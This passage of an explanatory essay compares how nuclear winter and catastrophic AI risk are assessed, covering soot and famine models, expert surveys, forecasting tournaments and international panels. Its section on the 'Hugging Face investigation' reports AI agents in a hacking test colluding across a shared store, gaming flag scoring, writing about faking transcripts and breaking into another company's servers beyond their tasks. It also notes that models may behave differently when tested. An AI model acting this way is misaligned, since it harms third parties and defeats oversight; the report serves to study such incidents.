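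In this small war, the figure of 255 million depends more on the assumption that countries stop exporting food than on the cold, so it is misleading to quote it as deaths from nuclear winter. The team also estimated what would have happened if food trade had stopped in 2010, with no war and ordinary harvests. About 5% of people, or some 350 million, would have gone without the same ration. This is more than in the war scenario, where people also eat half of the grain that farmers would otherwise have fed to animals. If countries shared the world's remaining food evenly after the war, everyone would have enough for normal physical activity.

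In larger wars, soot matters far more:

| | India and Pakistan, smallest war | India and Pakistan, largest war | United States and allies against Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads on cities | 100 (15 kilotons each) | 500 (100 kilotons each) | 4,400 (100 kilotons each) |
| Soot in the stratosphere | 5 million tonnes | 47 million tonnes | 150 million tonnes |
| Fall in crop calories | 7% | up to 50% | about 90% |
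| People killed directly | 27 million | 164 million | 360 million |
| People without food after two years | 255 million | 2.5 billion | 5.3 billion |

The team thinks that if people shared food equally across the world, wasted none and ate all the grain now meant for animals, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot, but not with 150 million.

The estimates could be too high or too low. The team didn't allow for farmers switching to hardier crops, or for emergency foods such as seaweed and mushrooms, and either would save lives. They also left out shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination, and damage to crops from extra ultraviolet light. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* adds the collapse of water, power and financial systems far from any explosion. Nobody knows whether the omissions roughly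 cancel out.

### Would the soot get high enough?

Every later step depends on soot reaching the stratosphere, and researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designed the first atomic bombs and still designs warheads, doubt that much of it would. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, Reisner, D'Angelo, Koo and colleagues (2018) modelled the same 100 bombs but simulated the fireball and the fire instead of assuming how high the smoke would go. The simulated fires made 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below 5 million, but the vast majority stayed below about 12 kilometres, where rain soon removed much of it. They found no nuclear winter and only a small effect on global temperature, which they could not distinguish from normal variation after the first five years.

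The two sides disagree about the fire, but hardly at all about how soot would affect the climate. Both used the same climate model, and when the Los Alamos team put in 5 million tonnes of soot at the height their rivals had assumed, they got much the same cooling.

Alan Robock of Rutgers, Toon and Charles Bardeen, who all worked on the 2022 famine estimate, replied to the Los Alamos paper in 2019. According to Hess's summary, they thought the simulated fires had far too little fuel. The Los Alamos team had used data from a suburb of Atlanta, partly because a weapons laboratory was reluctant to pick a foreign city as a target. Robock and his colleagues calculated that these data gave about 1.4 kilograms of fuel per square metre in the area that a Hiroshima-sized bomb would burn, and 9 kilograms across the whole simulated area. A firestorm, in which many fires merge into a single rising column,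 needs at least 40 kilograms per square metre, and parts of Hamburg had between 120 and 470.

They also objected that the Los Alamos team had simulated a dry, stable atmosphere. In moist air, a large fire can create its own storm cloud, and the heat from condensing water lifts the smoke higher, though the cloud may also rain some of it out. They further objected that the simulated fires lasted 40 minutes, whereas Hiroshima burned for hours.

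The Los Alamos team answered with two more simulations, one with 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre and one with about 720, close to the top of their critics' range. They reported that the heavier load did produce a firestorm but still sent little soot to great heights. If they are right, fires with more fuel would still not send enough soot high enough to cause a nuclear winter.

A second American weapons laboratory, Lawrence Livermore, got a different answer. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (2020) describes simulations of the same war with moderate and heavy fuel loads. With 10 kilograms of fuel per square metre, rain cleared the soot quickly and the global climate did not change. With 160 kilograms, and 100 such fires burning at once, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 years in earlier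 simulations.

A good deal therefore depends on how much there is to burn in Karachi or Mumbai. Toon and his colleagues estimated that every large Indian and Pakistani city in their scenario had enough fuel for a firestorm. The Los Alamos team looked at the cities on Google Earth and saw mostly concrete. A blast might collapse concrete buildings onto their contents, which would then smoulder for lack of oxygen. Nobody has good measurements of the fuel or the smouldering.

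Still, people could get some of those measurements by surveying buildings, burning rubble in experiments and studying wildfires, which makes this disagreement much easier to settle with evidence than the one about whether deterrence works. In 2017, smoke from fires in British Columbia reached the stratosphere and sunlight lifted it higher, as Robock and Toon had predicted. That supports their account of the mechanism but is little help in estimating how much soot a war would produce, since recent giant wildfires each produced at most 0.02 million tonnes, less than half of one per cent of the amount in the smallest war scenario.

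In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, the historian Ross (2025) argues that scientists at universities and civilian agencies tend to find that nuclear war would cause severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. Ross thinks the laboratories have a stake in the answer because they benefit from weapons suited to a first strike. Those weapons would be much less useful if a successful first strike would wreck the attacker's own harvests, an outcome Robock and Toon call "self-assured destruction".

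A motive is a reason to check somebody's work, but it doesn't show a mistake. The university scientists have political aims too, as Ross accepts, and Livermore's result with the heavy fuel load doesn't fit the division very neatly. Ross's complaint about method is stronger. He writes that the weapons laboratories have far more money and computing power than the universities but don't work with them, so university scientists learn what the laboratories are doing from conference talks and published papers. The public would learn more from a joint simulation, using fuel loads and weather that both sides accepted in advance, than from more rival papers.

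### What the planners left out

From the late 1940s, American war planners estimated what a nuclear bomb would destroy by counting only the blast, although the fires from a large weapon could destroy a much wider area. They usually said that fire depends too much on the weather to predict. Lynn Eden, a scholar of military organisations at Stanford, tells this history in *Whole World on Fire* (2004).

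Eden doesn't believe this was the real reason. She traces the omission to the Second World War, when American air commanders tried to destroy particular factories and railways with high explosive. Their analysts collected data on blast and developed methods for calculating it. After the war their successors improved those methods because they already had these tools and knew how to solve this problem. In the 1980s Harold Brode, a physicist working on government contracts, and his colleagues developed a way to predict fire damage as well. Planners nearly adopted it in the early 1990s but decided against it.

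For decades, people with access to every secret left out one of the main effects of a nuclear weapon because it fell outside their routines, and nobody had to lie for this to happen. Brode saw what they missed, but he was close to being an insider himself, so this wasn't simply a case of outsiders correcting insiders. He could only advise, and the people he advised were free to carry on as before.

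Because the war plans left out fire damage, a president who asked how many people a strike would kill would hear too low a number. Each weapon appeared to destroy less than it really would, so planners needed more weapons to be confident of destroying a target. The omission also made nuclear winter hard for them to consider, because they could not estimate the soot without estimating the fires that produce it.

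According to Ross, the Defense Department has also confined its assessments to "prompt military effects", such as blast and local fallout. *Reevaluating the Unthinkable* summarises a 2024 report in which Scouras, Lauren Ice and Megan Proper argue that American security officials neglect nuclear winter. The complaint carries more weight because Scouras also thinks that campaigners exaggerate when they call nuclear war an extinction threat.

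Targeting estimates are narrow for an innocent reason. An officer planning a strike on a missile base wants to know whether the base will survive, and a bad harvest in Nigeria two years later does not affect that. The narrowness becomes a problem when political leaders treat a targeting estimate as an estimate of what the war would do.

### The National Academies study

In its defence legislation for 2021, Congress asked the National Academies, a private body that advises the American government on science, for an independent review of the environmental, social and economic effects of nuclear war. The academies had last done a comprehensive study of the subject in 1985. A committee of the academies published *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* in June 2025.

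The committee first used classified information to examine how government models estimate the smoke from nuclear explosions. It then reviewed open research on every step from the explosion to the effects on society, without running any models of its own. The National Academies did the work under a contract with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the weapons laboratories and also sponsored the Los Alamos study. The committee probably needed such a contract to see the classified models, but outsiders cannot check its assessment of them.

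The committee proposed that future researchers simulate four wars, using 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead. It criticised older studies for assuming tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, more than the world now has, or that every country would fire its whole arsenal. It thought countries were more likely to fire about half. The Rutgers team's largest war, with 4,400 warheads, is more than twice the size of the committee's largest.

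The committee found that uncertainty grows with each step in the chain and is worst near the start and the end. Researchers know too little about what would burn and what smoke it would give off, and they can't predict how people, markets and governments would behave. The committee's main recommendation was that several teams run the same scenarios through different models and compare the results, as climate scientists routinely do.

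The study did not connect any of its four war scenarios to an outcome. A member of Congress who reads it will learn a lot about why the answer is uncertain, but won't find a range for how many people would starve after 150 explosions. The committee also did not choose between Los Alamos and Rutgers. This was an honest response to the evidence, but it leaves the people who commissioned the study without a number to use, and officials who would prefer not to think about famine can cite the uncertainty as a reason to wait.

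The study's terms did not cover radioactive fallout. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists calls this a major limitation, and Susan Solomon, an atmospheric chemist on the committee, discussed it in an interview. By Toon's figures, fallout would kill about a tenth as many people as the explosions. In a large war that could still mean tens of millions of deaths, including people downwind in countries that nobody had attacked.

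At the launch, committee members urged researchers to look less at extreme cases and more at the "realm of possible outcomes", according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. This makes sense for testing models but would be a mistake for deciding policy, because rare extremes can make up most of the expected harm. If a war had a 90% chance of killing 300 million people and a 10% chance of killing 5 billion, the less likely outcome would contribute 500 million expected deaths and the more likely one 270 million.

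### The United Nations panel

In 2023 the scientific advisers to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons recommended a new global study of the effects of nuclear war (Global Issues, *A High-Level Panel of Scientists to Review Deadly Threats from Nuclear Weapons*, 2025). The United Nations had not done one since 1988. Ireland and New Zealand then drafted a resolution to set up an independent panel of 21 scientists.

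The General Assembly's disarmament committee approved the resolution in November 2024 by 144 votes to 3, with 30 abstentions. Britain, France and Russia voted against, and the United States abstained. Kuramitsu's *UN Members Conclude Annual Disarmament Discussion* (2024) gives the countries' reasons. The full Assembly confirmed the decision on 24 December by 136 votes to 3, with 29 abstentions. The same three countries voted against (UN General Assembly, *Nuclear war effects and scientific research*, 2024). India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea abstained, and the United States did not vote. China was the only country with nuclear weapons to vote in favour.

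The Foreign Office explained Britain's vote against the UN panel on nuclear war by saying that such a war would obviously be devastating. "We don't need an independent scientific panel to tell us that," a spokesperson said, in The Guardian's *UK says it voted against UN nuclear war panel*. The French ambassador thought the panel would add nothing new. The American ambassador doubted it would help prevent nuclear use, and warned against politicising it.

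The British argument is weak as a claim about science. Everyone agrees that 100 nuclear explosions in South Asian cities would be devastating there, but researchers at Los Alamos and Rutgers disagree about whether they would also cause hunger in Africa and the Middle East. The word "devastating" would be accurate in either case. The argument makes more sense as a claim about policy, because the panel's findings are of little use to the government if it would keep the same weapons whatever the panel found.

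They could be worth more to everyone else. Patricia Lewis, who headed the international security programme at Chatham House, told The Guardian that experts in the British ministries no doubt knew it all already, but many members of the public, and many other governments, did not. (Survey experiments suggest that people who learn about nuclear winter become less willing to support nuclear retaliation.)

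The Secretary-General, António Guterres, appointed the panel in July 2025. Its remit covers the effects of a nuclear war from the first days to decades later, including the radiological effects that Congress had left out of the American study. Members needed a doctorate, ten years' experience and a record of published research, according to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). Civil society and affected communities can give the panel evidence and advice but have no part in writing its conclusions.

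The United Nations' *Secretary-General Announces Members of Independent Scientific Panel on Effects of Nuclear War* names 21 members, several from opposite sides of the argument. Manvendra Dubey is a climate scientist at Los Alamos. Georgiy Stenchikov worked with Robock and Toon on the 2007 studies that revived nuclear winter research. Zhao Wuwen is from the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops China's nuclear weapons. Sébastien Philippe is one of the ban treaty's scientific advisers. If these four agree on a chapter about soot, it will carry more weight than anything either side has published alone.

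Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki, became the panel's co-deputy chair at its first meeting in September 2025. He told reporters that the panel hoped to influence the nuclear states by showing that a nuclear war "would annihilate the human race", The Japan Times reported. Few people have better reason to want these weapons gone. But he announced the conclusion two years before the report was due, and a government that wants to dismiss the report as political can now quote him. Most of the research also does not support that conclusion. The Rutgers team's worst case, in which more than 5 billion people starve, leaves more than a billion alive.

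The panel will report to the General Assembly in 2027. Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026) describes how the panel consulted governments, scientists and campaigners in New York in April 2026. *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026), published in November by Pugwash, an organisation of scientists who work on disarmament, still refers to the panel's assessment as under way. The panel appears to have published no interim findings.

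### Who would go hungry

Carl Sagan, one of the scientists who took nuclear winter to the public in 1983, warned that a war could be "absolutely devastating for nations far removed from the conflict". The Rutgers figures show how lopsided the harm could be. In the largest of the wars between India and Pakistan, the available food falls by 18% in India and 16% in Pakistan. It falls by 79% in the United States, 82% in China and 89% in Russia, where cold shortens a growing season that was short to begin with. (These figures cover only the effects of soot. The bombs would also destroy roads, ports and farms in India and Pakistan.)

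In the largest war scenario, the bombs fall on the United States, Russia, China, Japan, Germany, France and Britain. About 2.1 billion people lived in those seven countries in 2010, the year the team used for its population figures. Even if all of them starved, more than 3 billion of the 5.3 billion people without food would live elsewhere.

If Los Alamos is right, a war in South Asia would harm far fewer people in other countries, and most of the deaths would happen in South Asia. But people elsewhere have grounds to object even while scientists disagree about the risk. If Brazil's government took a one-in-five chance of starving Americans, Americans would consider that their business. Governments could also panic and ban food exports even if the soot never rose above the clouds.

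On this assessment, many people outside the nuclear states have a stake in the decision, which is one reason non-nuclear states claim a say. The assessment doesn't show that these people would decide better. A Kenyan farmer who would lose her harvest has no special insight into how Russia would react to an ultimatum, and her government might handle a crisis worse than Washington would. Someone who thinks only competence should count can accept every figure in the Rutgers paper without changing their mind about who should decide.

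Supporters of deterrence also reply that the threat works because the consequences are terrible. An assessment of consequences covers only half of the risk, since expected deaths are the chance of a war multiplied by the number of people it would kill. Suppose a war would kill 1 billion people and has a 1% chance of happening each year, which makes 10 million expected deaths a year. If scientists then found that it would kill 2 billion, and the news frightened leaders enough to cut the chance to 0.4%, expected deaths would fall to 8 million. On this view, people in neutral countries also benefit from the weapons, even though nobody consulted them.

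The arithmetic is sound, but nobody can measure how much, if at all, a more frightening estimate would reduce the chance of war. Nuclear winter could also weaken the threat that deterrence depends on. If retaliating would bring famine on a country's own survivors and its allies, an enemy may doubt that the country's leader would retaliate. Supporters can answer that even a small chance of retaliation is frightening enough. That may be true, but it is a judgment about how leaders think, which atmospheric scientists cannot settle and security experts have had little chance to test.

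Florian Ulrich Jehn, a food security researcher, argues in a May 2026 series in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that it makes sense for countries without nuclear weapons to prepare for a nuclear winter, even though they have no say in whether one happens. They could decide to build up grain stores and agree in advance to keep exporting to one another. After a small nuclear war, such agreements could prevent much of the famine.

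## How the risk from advanced AI is assessed

The Rutgers team could model a nuclear war from the explosions to the famine because scientists agree on most of the steps in between. Nobody can do this for an AI catastrophe. Researchers disagree about how advanced AI might cause one, how likely that is and how bad it would be, and they have no past cases to count. They rely instead on surveys of AI researchers, structured forecasts, tests of what models can do, and investigations of accidents.

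### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed AI researchers about the future of their field since 2016. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 but published the results in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the group wrote to 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal. About 10% replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after the group removed people it had invited by mistake.

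The most quoted question was how likely it is that future AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023. The mean was 18.3%, because some researchers gave much higher figures. A quarter put the chance at 25% or more. These estimates cover more than extinction, since a researcher could also count an outcome in which people live comfortably but permanently lose control of their future.

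AI Impacts randomly gives people different versions of this question to test the effect of wording. In 2023 all three versions had a median of 5% or 10%, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, which suggests that the wording matters little. Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive vary much more between similar-sounding questions. In the latest survey, researchers gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but they gave an even chance of every occupation being automated only by 2098. AI Impacts isn't sure why the answers are 56 years apart.

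Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, an article about the 2023 survey, objected that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea. Researchers who are frightened of AI may also be more likely to reply. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, looked for this kind of bias in 2023 and found that most groups responded at similar rates. But they didn't know the opinions of the people who didn't reply, so they couldn't compare response rates by level of concern.

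The latest survey probably has too few researchers from the leading companies, which publish less than they used to. Those researchers know the most about unreleased models, and many would profit from selling them. Palisade Research, a non-profit, recorded interviews with 22 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports some of their estimates. Geoffrey Irving, who worked at two of the companies, put the chance of extinction at about half. Neel Nanda of DeepMind said at least 10%, which he called absurdly high. Palisade found the interviewees through its own contacts and admits that too many came from safety teams. One interviewee, Mary Phuong, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because DeepMind pays her.

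Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate". International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that he also said nobody knows how to estimate that chance. Both remarks seem relevant to the surveys, in which thousands of informed people take the danger seriously but give figures that aren't measurements.

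The figures also do not establish what should be done. In AI Impacts' survey, 34% of researchers wanted AI to develop faster over the next five years, 34% wanted it to develop more slowly, and 29% were content with the current pace. Portfolio also mentions a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern. This does not contradict the risk estimates, since a person can think there is a one-in-ten chance of disaster and still worry more from day to day about faked videos.

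### Forecasting tournaments and panels

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit group, tries to get more considered answers by making people explain and defend their estimates. From June to October 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Hadshar describes in a summary written with the institute. The participants were 80 superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests, and 89 experts. In four stages, they worked alone and then in teams whose members tried to persuade one another.

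AI experts and superforecasters mostly failed to persuade each other in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For an AI catastrophe that killed at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and about 2%. Nuclear experts and superforecasters were much closer on a nuclear catastrophe of that size, at 8% and 4%.

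The way the institute recruited its experts may explain part of the gap. The institute reported that 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and many of its members consider AI a leading threat to humanity. Attending the meetings may have raised the experts' estimates, or they may have attended because they already feared AI.

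In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute gave 11 sceptics and 11 people who were worried about AI eight weeks to work out why they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group lowered its median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. Both groups looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was independent testers concluding that a model could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, but they expected even this to close only a little of the gap. Their views on the next thousand years were much closer, so much of their disagreement was over how soon AI might become dangerous.

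Nobody can score these forecasts until 2100, but both groups did badly on a related question that has already been settled. According to EA Crux Project's *Expert Opinion*, the superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. The experts were less wrong, but a single question is little to judge them on. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, says more broadly that AI experts have no track record of predicting AI that matches people at everything.

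The Forecasting Research Institute now runs a standing panel. In a 2025 round, described in *Wave 2* (2025), the panel included 277 experts, of whom 63 were computer scientists and the rest were economists, industry professionals and staff of policy institutes. It also included 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public.

In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that by the end of 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median expert put the chance at 62%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. Superforecasters were more worried than the experts this time, at 70%, and the public's figure was 35%.

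The experts' estimates for a far larger catastrophe, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, depended on how capable AI becomes. The median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, and at 10% if by then it can match or beat the best people at both mental and physical tasks. These estimates give some support to the eight-week project's finding that people often disagree about the danger because they disagree about how fast AI will advance.

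| Who answered | What they estimated | Median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2024 | AI causes extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no deadline | 10% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 2% |
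| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 | 10% |

People often quote these figures side by side, but only those in the second and third rows are answers to the same question. The original report of a forecast can also be wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked what share of panellists would later say that a given scenario had come true, but when it launched its panel, it presented the answers as the chance of the scenario itself. A reader pointed out the mistake in the discussion below the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, and the institute corrected it.

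The word "catastrophe" also covers very different amounts of harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. The 272 participants thought that, if governments and companies carried on as usual, 18 of 24 AI risks each had a more than 10% chance of leading to catastrophic outcomes by 2030. Such outcomes included more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. Hurricane Katrina cost the United States more than $100 billion, so readers can infer little from these estimates about the chance of losing civilisation.

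### Testing models against company thresholds

Developers can test their existing models against company thresholds, such as a limit on how much a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Staff choose tasks that stand in for the dangerous activity and give them to the model with its safeguards weakened or removed.

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework tracked biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model counted as "High" if it could make existing routes to severe harm much easier, and "Critical" if it could open up new ones. Severe harm meant the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In July 2025 OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, as High for biology. It said it was taking precautions even though it had no definite evidence that the model could help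 a novice cause severe harm.

In one test of Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, Anthropic gave small groups of people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, and another could also use the model. Graders gave the first group's plans an average score of 25% and the second group's 63%, about two and a half times as high. Anthropic had calculated that a fivefold improvement would mean significant extra risk. After considering this and other tests, it decided it could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for stricter safeguards, and applied them.

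Both companies erred on the side of caution, somewhat to their own disadvantage. But a written plan is much less than a weapon, and nobody knows exactly how a better score translates into more attacks. It is also unclear why the threshold should be five times rather than two or ten. The company that sets the threshold wants to sell the model, chooses the tasks, and decides when its staff have tried hard enough to bring out what the model can do.

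Assessments of the risk from advanced AI are hard for outsiders to check. OpenAI described Astra, the model it released in September 2026, as safer than earlier ones. Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, said it may also be less transparent, according to Insider.gr's *Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;*.

Governments sometimes act on their own judgement of a model. On 12 June 2026 the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that the company had already released both. The institute's experts gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict a model's initial release on safety grounds by 2030.

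### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026 an OpenAI test of a dangerous capability became an accident. The test was ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which AI agents try to exploit known flaws in software. An agent proves it succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible.

METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI agents can do, reconstructs what happened next in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

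1. **Contact.** OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all downloaded software from the same internal store. On 8 July one agent started leaving messages there. About 1,200 eventually joined in, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July.
2. **Cheating.** Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without doing the tasks. They held back from using them because, according to their written reasoning, the automatic scorer would check how they had got them. OpenAI had set up no such check.
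3. **The attack.** The agents then looked for clues about the scorer in records of other runs. On 10 July one of them found working login details for Hugging Face exposed on the internet. The next day agents broke into the company's servers. About 700 took part, although their reasoning showed that they recognised the attack was outside their assigned tasks.
4. **The end.** Activity fell sharply on 12 July, when many of the agents' runs stopped. The investigators don't know why so many stopped at once.

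The investigators were two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. This was far too much for three people to read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models OpenAI had been running in the tests. METR took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

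OpenAI set the dates the investigation covered and could remove any non-public information from the report. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the report notes. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies were adequate. The investigators also had no access to the main model involved. They admit that they worried about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this influenced some of their drafting choices, but they stand by their conclusions.

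*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI released its own findings on the same day. The METR team had not seen these findings beforehand and did not check them. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it would take weeks or months to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the remedies would work.

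One of the investigators, giving a personal view in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot, perhaps the last. A reader replied that the agents might simply have been trying very hard to complete their tasks, and that communicating or hiding information helped them do so. METR's evidence fits this explanation fairly well. Where agents wrote about faking their transcripts, they always aimed to fool the scorer rather than people. But an agent that breaks into another company's servers to pass a test is dangerous even if it has no other aim, and the investigator can reasonably point out that future agents will be more capable.

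The attack shows that hundreds of agents can coordinate and that a leading company can fail to keep them apart. It provides little evidence about whether the chance of extinction is 0.38% or 10%. The details of the attack are public because OpenAI invited the investigators in. Such access could become more routine if companies embed evaluators, as they have promised.

### Two international bodies

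Governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which covers what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how to reduce them. It makes no policy recommendations. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who shared the Turing Award, his field's highest honour, with Hinton. The first edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, with advice from people nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations.

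The second edition reports that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently when tested. It also notes that experts disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI. The United States backed the first edition but not the second, Bengio told Time magazine.

The United Nations has a separate body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly set up in August 2025. Minkara, writing for the UN's Washington office, says its 40 members come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations. They serve until February 2029 and must report every year on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. Secretary-General Guterres chose them from more than 2,600 candidates. According to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*, they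 serve in a personal capacity, so they are not supposed to speak for their governments.

The United States insisted on a vote over the appointments to the panel. The UN recorded 117 countries in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, against, with Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. American diplomats argued that the UN was overreaching. Guterres, quoted by Newsday, argued that the panel would let all countries take part "on an equal footing", whatever their technical capacity. Most countries have no leading AI company and no institute able to test the newest models. Without such a panel, they depend on what American and Chinese developers choose to publish.

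The United States had already turned against UN discussion of military AI. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) describes two votes in the General Assembly's disarmament committee on 6 November 2025. The first resolution called for countries to address the risks of military AI and exchange views on it at a three-day meeting. It passed by 166 votes to 5, with the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi against. The second, on AI in the systems that control nuclear weapons, called on nuclear states to make sure humans keep the final say over the weapons' use. It passed by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the United States and Russia again voted against.

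The American delegation said the first resolution risked "creating a global governance regime" with centralised control over a critical technology. The United States had supported a similar resolution a year earlier. A three-day meeting has no power over anyone, but international studies of a danger sometimes lead to treaties about it, so the American fear isn't absurd. That fear is still a reason to oppose a treaty, not to avoid studying the danger.

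### How this differs from nuclear war

The chance of a nuclear war is about as hard to measure as the chance of an AI catastrophe, but the consequences of a nuclear war are easier to study. Researchers at Los Alamos and Rutgers disagree mainly about how cities burn, and better measurements would help to settle that. In eight weeks, the sceptics and the worried forecasters found no measurement that would help as much to settle their disagreement about AI.

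One reason is that they disagree about the mechanism. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers from companies and universities. An intelligence explosion would happen if AI built better AI, which built still better AI, at an accelerating pace. The researchers disagreed about whether this is possible, when it might happen and how risky it would be. Someone who expects it will see today's test results as an early stage of a process that could soon advance beyond what the tests can measure, while someone who thinks it impossible will read the same results as a list of faults to fix.

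Outsiders can also assess nuclear risk more easily than AI risk. Weapons laboratories produce some of the evidence on nuclear winter, but a university team can make an independent estimate from public data and a climate model. To test an unreleased AI model, outsiders need the developer's permission, and training an equivalent model themselves would cost far too much.

### Has any group earned the final say?

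Either the AI experts or the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament may have been right, so their disagreement doesn't quite prove that no group of experts has earned the right to decide alone. But a group that claims authority because it knows best must give others some way to recognise that it does, and neither group yet has a record of correct predictions about AI catastrophes. The argument also applies to the companies. They have no better record, and they will go on making the decisions if everyone waits for some group to prove itself.

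This conclusion has limits. Experts and superforecasters on the 2026 panel differed by only eight percentage points on the chance of a major harm by 2050, so it can be an exaggeration to say that the experts disagree. People who can't predict the future of AI can still know a great deal about it. The METR team could establish in a few days what 700 agents had done and why, which a parliament or a jury could not have done. This knowledge gives such people a strong claim to investigate and advise.

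Defenders of expert control can reply that the public has even less basis for estimating the risk, which is probably true. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction, the median answer was 5%. When it changed the format of the question, the median was 1 in 15 million. A referendum on the size of the risk would therefore not help anyone estimate it. Question format affects experts' answers too, as the gap between 2042 and 2098 shows, but their answers to the extinction question held fairly steady.

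Citizens don't have to make their own estimate, though. Juries regularly reach verdicts after hearing expert witnesses contradict each other, without becoming experts themselves. Citizens could be told that careful people put the chance of extinction from AI this century anywhere from well under 1% to 10% or more, and why those estimates differ. The public's ignorance is also partly due to developers keeping their evidence private, so developers can hardly use that ignorance as a reason to exclude the public. Even the superforecasters' 0.38%, the lowest figure in the table, is about 1 chance in 260, and Dahl's objection to letting specialists choose such gambles for everyone applies to forecasters too.

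## Who sets the level of acceptable risk

To decide whether a risk is worth running, somebody must estimate it and also choose an acceptable-risk criterion, a rule for how likely and how severe a harm people may risk for a given benefit. Two people can agree that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of ending the world and still disagree about going ahead, because only one of them thinks the knowledge is worth the risk. Governments set such limits for radiation and toxic chemicals but have rarely set them for global catastrophe. The people running a project have often chosen the limit themselves, sometimes without realizing it.

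### The collider and the 120 deaths

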